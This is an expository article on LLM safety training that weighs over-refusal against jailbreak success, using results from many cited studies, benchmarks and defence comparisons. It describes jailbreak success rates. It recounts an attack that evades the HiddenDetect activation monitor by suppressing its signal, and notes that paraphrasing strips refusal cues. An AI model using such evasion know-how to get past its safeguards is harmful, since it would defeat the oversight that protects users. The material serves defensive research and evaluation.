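A model that refuses a plain harmful request but answers a disguised version can already produce the right response. Consistency training teaches it to give the same response to both. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, uses the model's response to the plain request as the training target for the jailbroken version. In the threshold example, this should move the scores of jailbroken requests towards those of plain harmful ones, so that moving the threshold to reduce over-refusal lets fewer of them through.

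*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports results for both errors in Google's Gemma models. One version of the method trains the model to produce similar activations on the two requests, and another trains it to give similar replies. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 27B.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
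|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 44.4% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| Matching activations | 13.5% | 24.6% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| Matching replies | 3.5% | 17.4% | 72.1% | 90.5% |
| DPO | 1.8% | 13.3% | 73.3% | 88.5% |

Matching activations prevented most of the attacks on ClearHarm and slightly improved responses to harmless requests. Matching replies prevented more attacks but made responses to harmless requests slightly worse. This training raised refusals on WildJailbreak from 6.7% to 9.5%. Moving a refusal threshold alone would have raised them to about 81% for the same reduction in attack success on ClearHarm. DPO did far better here than in the HARC comparison, which suggests that its high over-refusal there came from the training data or settings.

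Chen and colleagues work on the other side of the boundary. In Llama 2, they found that harmful and pseudo-harmful requests looked distinct at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. Their method, GOAL, therefore adds a loss that separates the two groups at the last layer. It also changes the training steps for pseudo-harmful requests. If g is the gradient for one such example with a helpful answer, GOAL uses

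g̃ = g − Pg,

where P projects onto the main directions of the gradients from harmful examples. To a first approximation, learning to answer a prop-knife question then leaves the model's parameters unchanged along the directions that teach it to refuse. Chen and colleagues report relative gains over the next-best methods of up to 14.03% in reducing over-refusal and 1.20% in safety. Xue and colleagues' trigger-matched data improved the balance by a simpler route, through the choice of harmless examples.

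### Rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment

OpenAI has reported results on both errors for several years. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that had been part of the company's safety training since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*. It breaks a policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

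R = R(helpfulness) + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N.

The weights wᵢ are set so that ideal replies score higher than poor ones, such as a refusal of a harmless request or a harmful answer to a harmful request.

The researchers compared this with training on human ratings of safety. Their first model trained on these ratings refused every harmless request in the test, because the data contained too few low-rated refusals. The table shows the results after they fixed this.

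| Training | Unsafe replies, internal test | Over-refusals, internal test | Unsafe replies, WildChat | Over-refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 13.0% | 2.2% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| With human safety ratings | 1.0% | 15.6% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| With rule-based rewards | 6.1% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Mu and colleagues emphasise that rule-based rewards gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. But if we count replies without unsafe content as refusals, d′ on the internal test is 3.1 for the first model, 3.4 for the second and 3.2 for the third, so the three differ mostly in how readily they refuse. On the public data, d′ is 3.1, 4.6 and 4.3, so both kinds of safety training helped the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but rule-based rewards did no better at this than human ratings. Their advantage was a more useful threshold for refusing and much less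 human labelling. The calculation is rough, particularly since 0.5% on XSTest is a single question.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) taught reasoning models the text of the safety policy. The company first generated examples with the relevant policy in the prompt, then removed the policy and trained the model on the resulting reasoning and replies. It then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the policy. The resulting model, o1, achieved a better combination of jailbreak resistance on StrongREJECT and correct answers on XSTest than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, o1 also differed from those models in general ability and reasoned before answering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the policy.

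More recent work on reasoning models also reports progress on both errors. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) finds that learning from varied cases generalises better than relying on a fixed list of rules, and reports better safety and less over-refusal on XSTest. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes rewarding a model for exploring risky interpretations in its reasoning and then returning to a safe answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between the two errors among open models of its type and size.

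In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 54% of harmless XSTest questions after training with a new method, compared with 30% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. The researchers left the original models out of this comparison because those models already answered most harmless questions. The method therefore limits the over-refusal caused by further safety training, but does not make the model less prone to over-refusal than it was at the start.

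### Safe completions

The approach that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which Yuan and colleagues call safe completion, allows three kinds of response. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

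r = h · s.

Suppose a full answer to an ambiguous request has h = 1 and s = 0, general guidance has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0. The model learns to give the guidance and doesn't need to work out whether the user is a criminal. A bare refusal gets no reward, just like a seriously harmful answer, but a refusal with useful alternatives gets some.

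The researchers compared safe completions with refusal training on otherwise matched models. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, safe completions improved safety for ambiguous requests and left it about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. In a separate test, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

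GPT-5's mistakes also tended to be less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for the earlier o3 model. This comparison is less controlled, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

Graded answers can improve the trade-off even if the model cannot tell honest users from malicious ones. Suppose a reply contains a share d of the requested detail, its value to an honest user is √d, and the harm from a malicious user is d². These formulas are invented to illustrate a case where general information provides most of the value and the final details add most of the harm. At d = 0.5, the honest user gets 71% of the value of a full answer, and the malicious user causes 25% of the harm. If the model instead answered a random quarter of such requests in full and refused the rest, it would cause the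 same harm on average but provide only 25% of the value.

A developer who chooses this approach still faces the trade-off when setting the limit on detail. Raising d to 0.8 increases the value to 89% and the harm to 64%. OpenAI's policy now sets the limit according to whether a reply would provide "meaningful facilitation" of wrongdoing. The model can now answer in general terms some requests that the old policy required it to refuse, so some of the reduction in refusals reflects a more permissive policy rather than better judgement.

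### What counts as an answer

Safe completions also make over-refusal harder to measure. In OpenAI's fireworks example, the user's purpose was unclear. o3 answered fully, whereas GPT-5 declined to give specific figures and offered safety guidance. A professional who needed those figures would get less help from GPT-5 than from o3, and classifying the reply as a safe completion does not settle whether GPT-5 should have provided them.

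The helpfulness scores do not show that over-refusal fell, either. Yuan and colleagues averaged them only over safe replies, and the largest gain in their matched comparison, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious requests. A more constructive refusal may well be better for the user, but it does not reduce over-refusal. The prompts also came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than a collection of jailbreaks, so the results are only indirect evidence about resistance to deliberate attacks.

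*UpSafe°C* (2025) shows how much a measured improvement can depend on whether partial refusals count as refusals. On 1,000 hard but harmless requests from OR-Bench, its method reduced full refusals from 39.9% under ordinary safety fine-tuning to 30.1%. But partial refusals rose from 1.0% to 9.7%, so full answers rose only from 59.1% to 60.2%.

Partial answers to harmful requests cause the same difficulty. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that nine of 18 frontier models gave partial answers to sensitive biology prompts, and noted that such answers could range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to harmless related information. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore treats refusal as only one step in judging a reply's safety.

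In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a model trained on both jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes answered the two in a similar way, helping with the legitimate part, withholding the risky part and offering an alternative. The researchers chose these examples by hand, but they also found broader evidence of the similarity. The model ended 20% of its safe replies to jailbreaks with a closing phrase typical of its over-refusal training data, while models trained only on safety data never did. A model that can respond to both kinds of request in the same way depends less on telling them apart.

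### Adjusting a better method

Researchers who varied a method's settings have usually found that a trade-off remains. Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in training with rule-based rewards and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. But a larger grading model reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about the same, so better grading during training improved the trade-off. López-Ávila and colleagues found that the mix of training data determined where a model fell between the two errors. Changing TRACE's penalty also reduced one error while increasing the other, and LLM-VA moved different models in opposite directions.

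HARC has no comparable series of results because the researchers switched parts of its loss on and off but did not vary the loss's overall strength. Adding DPO after HARC cut attack success in Llama 8B from 0.092 to 0.015 but raised false refusals from 0.035 to 0.100 on XSTest and from 0.081 to 0.195 on CoCoNot. In Qwen 7B, it raised both attack success and false refusals.

The signal detection formulas give a rough estimate of the effect of moving only the threshold in Llama 8B. Reducing false refusals on XSTest from 5% to 1% would raise attack success from about 59% to 82% with the original model, and from about 7% to 21% with HARC.

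## What joint benchmarks and deployed systems show

Studies of steering and training mostly measure false refusals with three test sets, XSTest, PHTest and OR-Bench. Each contains a different mix of harmless requests, so a model's false refusal rate depends a good deal on the test set.

### Three collections of harmless requests

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types, including words with a second meaning, figures of speech, violence in video games and private details of fictional characters. They then changed the safe questions as little as possible to make 200 unsafe ones. For example, a question about killing (stopping) a Python process became one about killing a person. They also labelled the replies by hand, counting a reply that only suggested an alternative as a full refusal and one that objected and then answered as a partial refusal.

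XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has become too easy for many models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all the safe questions properly, and a Stanford record of 81 models' results lists the test as saturated. At this level, a model with a false refusal rate of 3% wrongly refuses only five more questions than a model with a rate of 1%.

In *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a tool that generates harmless requests likely to make a chosen model refuse. They used it to produce PHTest, a dataset about ten times larger than earlier ones. Some of its requests provoke refusals without containing any sensitive words. They also labeled controversial requests separately, because people disagree about whether these are harmful.

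OR-Bench is larger still, with 80,000 requests. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless requests. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. A request they flagged still entered the set if another model's answer to it was safe. OR-Bench-Hard contains about 1,000 of these requests that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests to detect models that answer everything.

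Cui and colleagues count a refusal as over-refusal whenever a safe and plausible answer is possible. This definition doesn't depend on the model's own policy, so it also covers refusals that the developer intended.

Some of the requests may also be harmful. When checked against expert labels, the three voting models passed 16% of harmful requests as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the rewritten requests were harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. The share could be much higher in OR-Bench-Hard, because models refuse harmful requests more readily than harmless ones. If a harmful request were ten times as likely as a harmless one to enter the hard set, the share would rise to about 15%. A model that refused a tenth of OR-Bench-Hard might then be refusing few harmless requests.

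The choice of requests also affects comparisons between models. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* used activations to select requests near the decision boundary. Models refused these requests much more often than those in OR-Bench's general pool. The refusal rate rose sharply for Llama 2 models, which had refused relatively few requests from the general pool, but was more stable for DeepSeek-R1.

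### A correlation of 0.89 in 2024

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families and ranked them separately by how often they refused harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that for most models, more safety simply means more over-refusal.

The harmful requests were undisguised, so the correlation does not concern jailbreaks. It also covers models that differ in size, training data and general ability, so it can't show what would happen if a developer adjusted one of them. Comparing successive versions of the same model is more informative. The table shows how often some of these versions refused the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, and how their refusal of harmful requests changed.

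| Models | Harmless refused, earlier model | Harmless refused, later model | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 and 2024 versions | 57.4% | 12.7% | Fell, to about 62% |
| Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | 96.0% | 3.0% | Fell |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Pro | 9.7% | 88.0% | Rose |
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0% | 43.8% | Stayed high |

The first three rows show the usual trade-off, with Gemini moving in the opposite direction from GPT-3.5 and Llama. Claude is a partial exception. The later models' improvement is probably exaggerated, because OR-Bench-Hard consists of requests that certain models had already refused. Those models are bound to do badly on it, which gives an advantage to models that were not used in the selection. Claude 2.1, for example, refused 99.8% of the hard set but 73% of the full one.

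GPT-4 Turbo is a better example of progress on both errors. It refused 12.7% of OR-Bench-Hard, the same share as the 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Cui and colleagues found the GPT-4 models much safer on harmful requests. A shared threshold cannot explain this difference, so GPT-4 Turbo must have been better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Changing the system prompt can move a model along a single trade-off curve. When Cui and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, its refusal rate rose from 62% to about 97% on harmful requests and from 12.7% to about 68% on harmless ones. d′ was about 1.4 both before and after, which is what we would expect if the prompt had only lowered the threshold for refusing. A similar instruction worked better on Mistral Large, which refused about 20 percentage points more of the harmful requests and only about 10 points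 more of the harmless ones.

It is unclear whether the 0.89 correlation would hold for the models of 2026. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that newer models still differ a good deal in how well they separate safe from unsafe requests, but those differences do not determine the correlation. The correlation could also stay at 0.89 even if the models had improved. For example, if every developer halved both error rates, the models would keep their order in both rankings. To detect progress, researchers need the error rates themselves, measured on requests that have not become too easy.

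### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced an index that scores over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests together. The index combines five evaluations. Four are the firm's versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

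*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests models for both harmful compliance and over-refusal. It contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on national security and public safety. According to Scale Labs, each prompt has a harmless counterpart to test for over-refusal, and a panel of language models judges the replies against criteria written for that prompt.

The Safety Index also includes both harmful and harmless requests for each type of harm, and initially covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment. This makes errors easier to define but excludes many of the ambiguous requests that are hardest for models.

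The score is a mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusal. If R and C are these rates and w is the weight, a simple version is

S = wR + (1 − w)C.

Suppose that w is 0.7. The two models in the next table are invented.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
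|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65% | 86 |
| B | 83% | 93% | 86 |

Model A refuses 35% of harmless requests, five times as many as model B. Model B answers 17% of harmful requests, more than three times as many as model A. A hospital that wants help with drug overdoses and a company that runs a chatbot for children would probably choose different models, but both models get the same score.

The weighting can also reward a change of threshold, even when the model gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a model with a d′ of 2 that refuses 84% of harmful requests and answers 84% of harmless ones scores 84. Lowering its threshold so that it refuses 92% of harmful requests but answers only 72% of harmless ones raises the score to 86, the highest possible at that d′. The lower threshold may be the right choice for very dangerous topics.

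Combining plain and adversarial requests in one refusal rate would also hide a specific weakness to jailbreaks. If half the harmful requests used jailbreaks, model B's 83% refusal rate could mean that it refused 83% of each kind, or that it refused all the plain requests and only 66% of the jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé's steered models were similarly weaker against jailbreaks than against plain requests.

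Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, much as an attacker would use them, and runs open models locally without any separate safety classifiers. A refusal from a proprietary service may therefore come from the model or from a filter around it, and Artificial Analysis distinguishes the two. The distinction matters because a filter's refusal provides no evidence about the model's own decision boundary.

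### Attack rates for the newest models

Independent testers now publish attack results for new models soon after release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon were both released in November 2026. The chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Neon.

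These rates are low, but attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts on chemical weapons would succeed at least once about half the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are only rough guides because real attempts are not independent: an attacker can learn from failures, and some requests may never succeed.

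*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

Neither measure includes false refusals, so neither can show whether successive versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini have improved on both errors. To show that, a developer would have to report both rates for the same model version, with the same system prompt and filters.

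### Defences added to an existing model

Operators can also protect a model without retraining it, for example by adding instructions, rewording the user's request or checking the reply. An and colleagues found that some of these defences considerably increased false refusals, and Cui and colleagues saw the same with most of the defences they tried. Putting examples of refusals in the prompt made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B refuse more harmful requests, and more harmless ones, than any other defence tested.

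*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared 11 such defences on six open models. The table shows how often three of the models answered XSTest's unsafe questions with some of the defences in place.

| Defence | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.06% | 7.50% | 28.00% |
| Self-Defend (examines the request before answering) | 0% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
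| Llama Guard (a second model checks the reply) | 13.00% | 6.00% | 25.50% |
| Perplexity check (blocks improbable text) | 11.00% | 7.00% | 27.50% |
| Self-Paraphrase (rewords the request first) | 21.00% | 31.50% | 31.16% |

Self-Defend was the most effective, but with it Gemma fully refused more than half of XSTest's safe questions. Self-Paraphrase led to few false refusals but made all three models answer more unsafe questions, and Llama's rate more than quadrupled. This fits Xue and colleagues' account of wrong cues, because rewording a request can remove the wording that the model had learned to refuse. Rewording may also soften the request, in which case a harmless answer to the new version would look like a failure.

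The perplexity check had the worst trade-off. It barely reduced harmful answers, yet it often refused ordinary requests from a collection of real users' questions. However, it is designed to catch the strange-looking text of optimised suffixes, which fluent harmful questions don't contain. The experiment tested jailbreak defences on questions without jailbreaks, so it is better evidence of their side effects than of their benefits.

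*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares defences on both plain and jailbroken requests. The next table gives the share of harmful requests that Mistral 7B did not answer harmfully. The right-hand column averages over seven classes of attack.

| Defence | Plain requests (AdvBench) | Jailbroken requests |
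|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 12.3% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 18.7% |
| Trained vectors added to the prompt (DRO) | 98.8% | 28.8% |
| Model judges its own reply (SelfEval) | 91.3% | 93.6% |
| Checks while the model writes (SafeProbing) | 97.3% | 98.2% |

Examples of refusals stopped every harmful answer on AdvBench but stopped hardly any jailbreaks. The two methods that check the reply worked about equally well on both, probably because a harmful reply contains much the same information however the user disguises the request.

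### Filters with a threshold of their own

SafeProbing, the method that Zhao, Wang and colleagues propose, pauses at random points while the model writes. At each point, it adds "Note that this is" to the unfinished reply and measures how likely a fine-tuned copy of the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If that continuation is likely enough, it stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal. The researchers got the idea from jailbroken models that wrote harmful answers and then added a warning. These warnings suggest that a jailbroken model can still detect harm after it has started to answer, as the separate-steps view predicts.

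The check has its own threshold, so the developer still has to trade missed jailbreaks against refusals of harmless requests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe over-refusal with SafeProbing as low, but they also observe that methods that detect and block content tend to cause more of it than methods that change how the model replies. Their comparison used seven existing attacks, none designed to evade the check.

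A filter can nevertheless weaken the link between the two errors. Suppose that a model refuses a share f of pseudo-harmful requests and answers a share a of jailbroken ones. The filter wrongly blocks a share g of the first kind and catches a share c of the second. If the filter's mistakes are independent of the model's, the combined system has

false refusal rate: 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g)

attack success rate: a(1 − c).

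Adding a filter can only increase refusals if the model is unchanged, but a developer who trusts the filter can make the model itself more willing to answer. In the earlier threshold example, a strict model (τ = 1) refused 69% of pseudo-harmful requests and a lenient one (τ = 3) refused 7%. With a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of such requests, these rates rise to 70% and 9%. The next table shows how attack success depends on the filter.

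| Jailbreaks the filter catches | Attack success, strict model | Attack success, lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 84% |
| 85% | 2% | 13% |
| 95% | 1% | 4% |

The lenient model with the best filter makes far fewer errors of both kinds than the strict model alone. But the system now relies mostly on the filter for its safety. If an attacker finds a way past it, 84% of jailbreaks succeed, compared with 16% for the strict model. Requests that get past the model may also be more likely to get past the filter, and if so, the combined attack success rate would be higher than these figures.

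### Detectors that read activations

Some filters, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, use the text of the prompt and the reply. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists these classifiers among the few existing defences that cope well with pseudo-harmful requests, though they are resource-intensive to train. Other detectors read the model's activations, which takes less compute, but they may therefore depend on the same signals that a jailbreak suppresses.

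Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested HiddenDetect, which flags a prompt if its activations are similar enough to a refusal direction. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, then attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. The attack succeeded and escaped detection 78% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 90% of the time on Vicuna 7B. HiddenDetect caught almost none of the attacks because the attacker could suppress the signal it measured and still get a harmful answer.

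Their own detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of a fixed collection of harmless prompts, and records how the order of its nearest neighbours changes between layers. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreak prompts start close to harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. MTK learns the normal pattern from harmless prompts alone and flags any prompt that departs from it.

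On Llama 2 7B, the activation-based detector MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary requests and 2% of pseudo-harmful requests from OR-Bench. Attackers who knew how MTK worked had less success against it than against HiddenDetect, and MTK still caught 85% of their attempts on Vicuna 7B. A detector that relied only on how alarming a request looked would be very unlikely to flag pseudo-harmful requests less often than ordinary ones. The results are therefore some evidence that activations contain information that distinguishes pseudo-harmful requests from jailbreaks, which is needed to reduce both over-refusal and missed jailbreaks.

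The 95% figure may be optimistic. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also report an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on the same model. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random jailbreak higher than a random harmless prompt. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch only about 71% of jailbreaks at a 5% false alarm rate. The gap may arise because the scores are distributed differently, or because the 95% comes from attacks that were easier to detect than average.

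A false alarm rate of 5% is also too high for most chat services. The tests used equal numbers of harmless and jailbroken prompts, but real users rarely attempt jailbreaks. If one request in a thousand is a jailbreak, then out of 100,000 requests the detector would catch 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and block 4,995 harmless requests, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless. A provider would need a much stricter standard for flagging requests, and would then miss more attacks. False alarms would matter less if the detector were used only to choose which requests get a slower, more accurate check.

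### Designing a better joint test

Harmful and harmless requests in a joint test should match in framing as well as topic. If a test contains only harmful role-plays and plain harmless questions, a model that refused every role-play and answered everything else would get a perfect score, even though it would also refuse novelists' harmless role-plays. Adding harmless role-plays on the same topics would expose the problem. A full test includes harmful and harmless requests, each in plain form and in the same framing, and reports results separately for all four groups.

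As with steering that depends on the request, some of the attacks should target the complete system, including its filters. A test without such attacks would not have revealed HiddenDetect's main weakness.

Keyword matching is often good enough for counting outright refusals. Cui and colleagues found that its results differed from GPT-4's judgments by only 2.4% for responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for those from Llama 3 70B. Keyword matching works less well for partial answers and safe completions. Criteria written for each request, like those in FORTRESS, let a judge check for the specific information that matters.

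The test should also vary how readily the system refuses and report both error rates at each setting, to show the whole trade-off curve. For a chat service, the most useful part of the curve is where false refusals on ordinary traffic are well below 1%. Outsiders can measure part of the curve by changing the system prompt, as Cui and colleagues did. They usually cannot adjust the provider's filters, so only the provider can measure the curve for the whole system.
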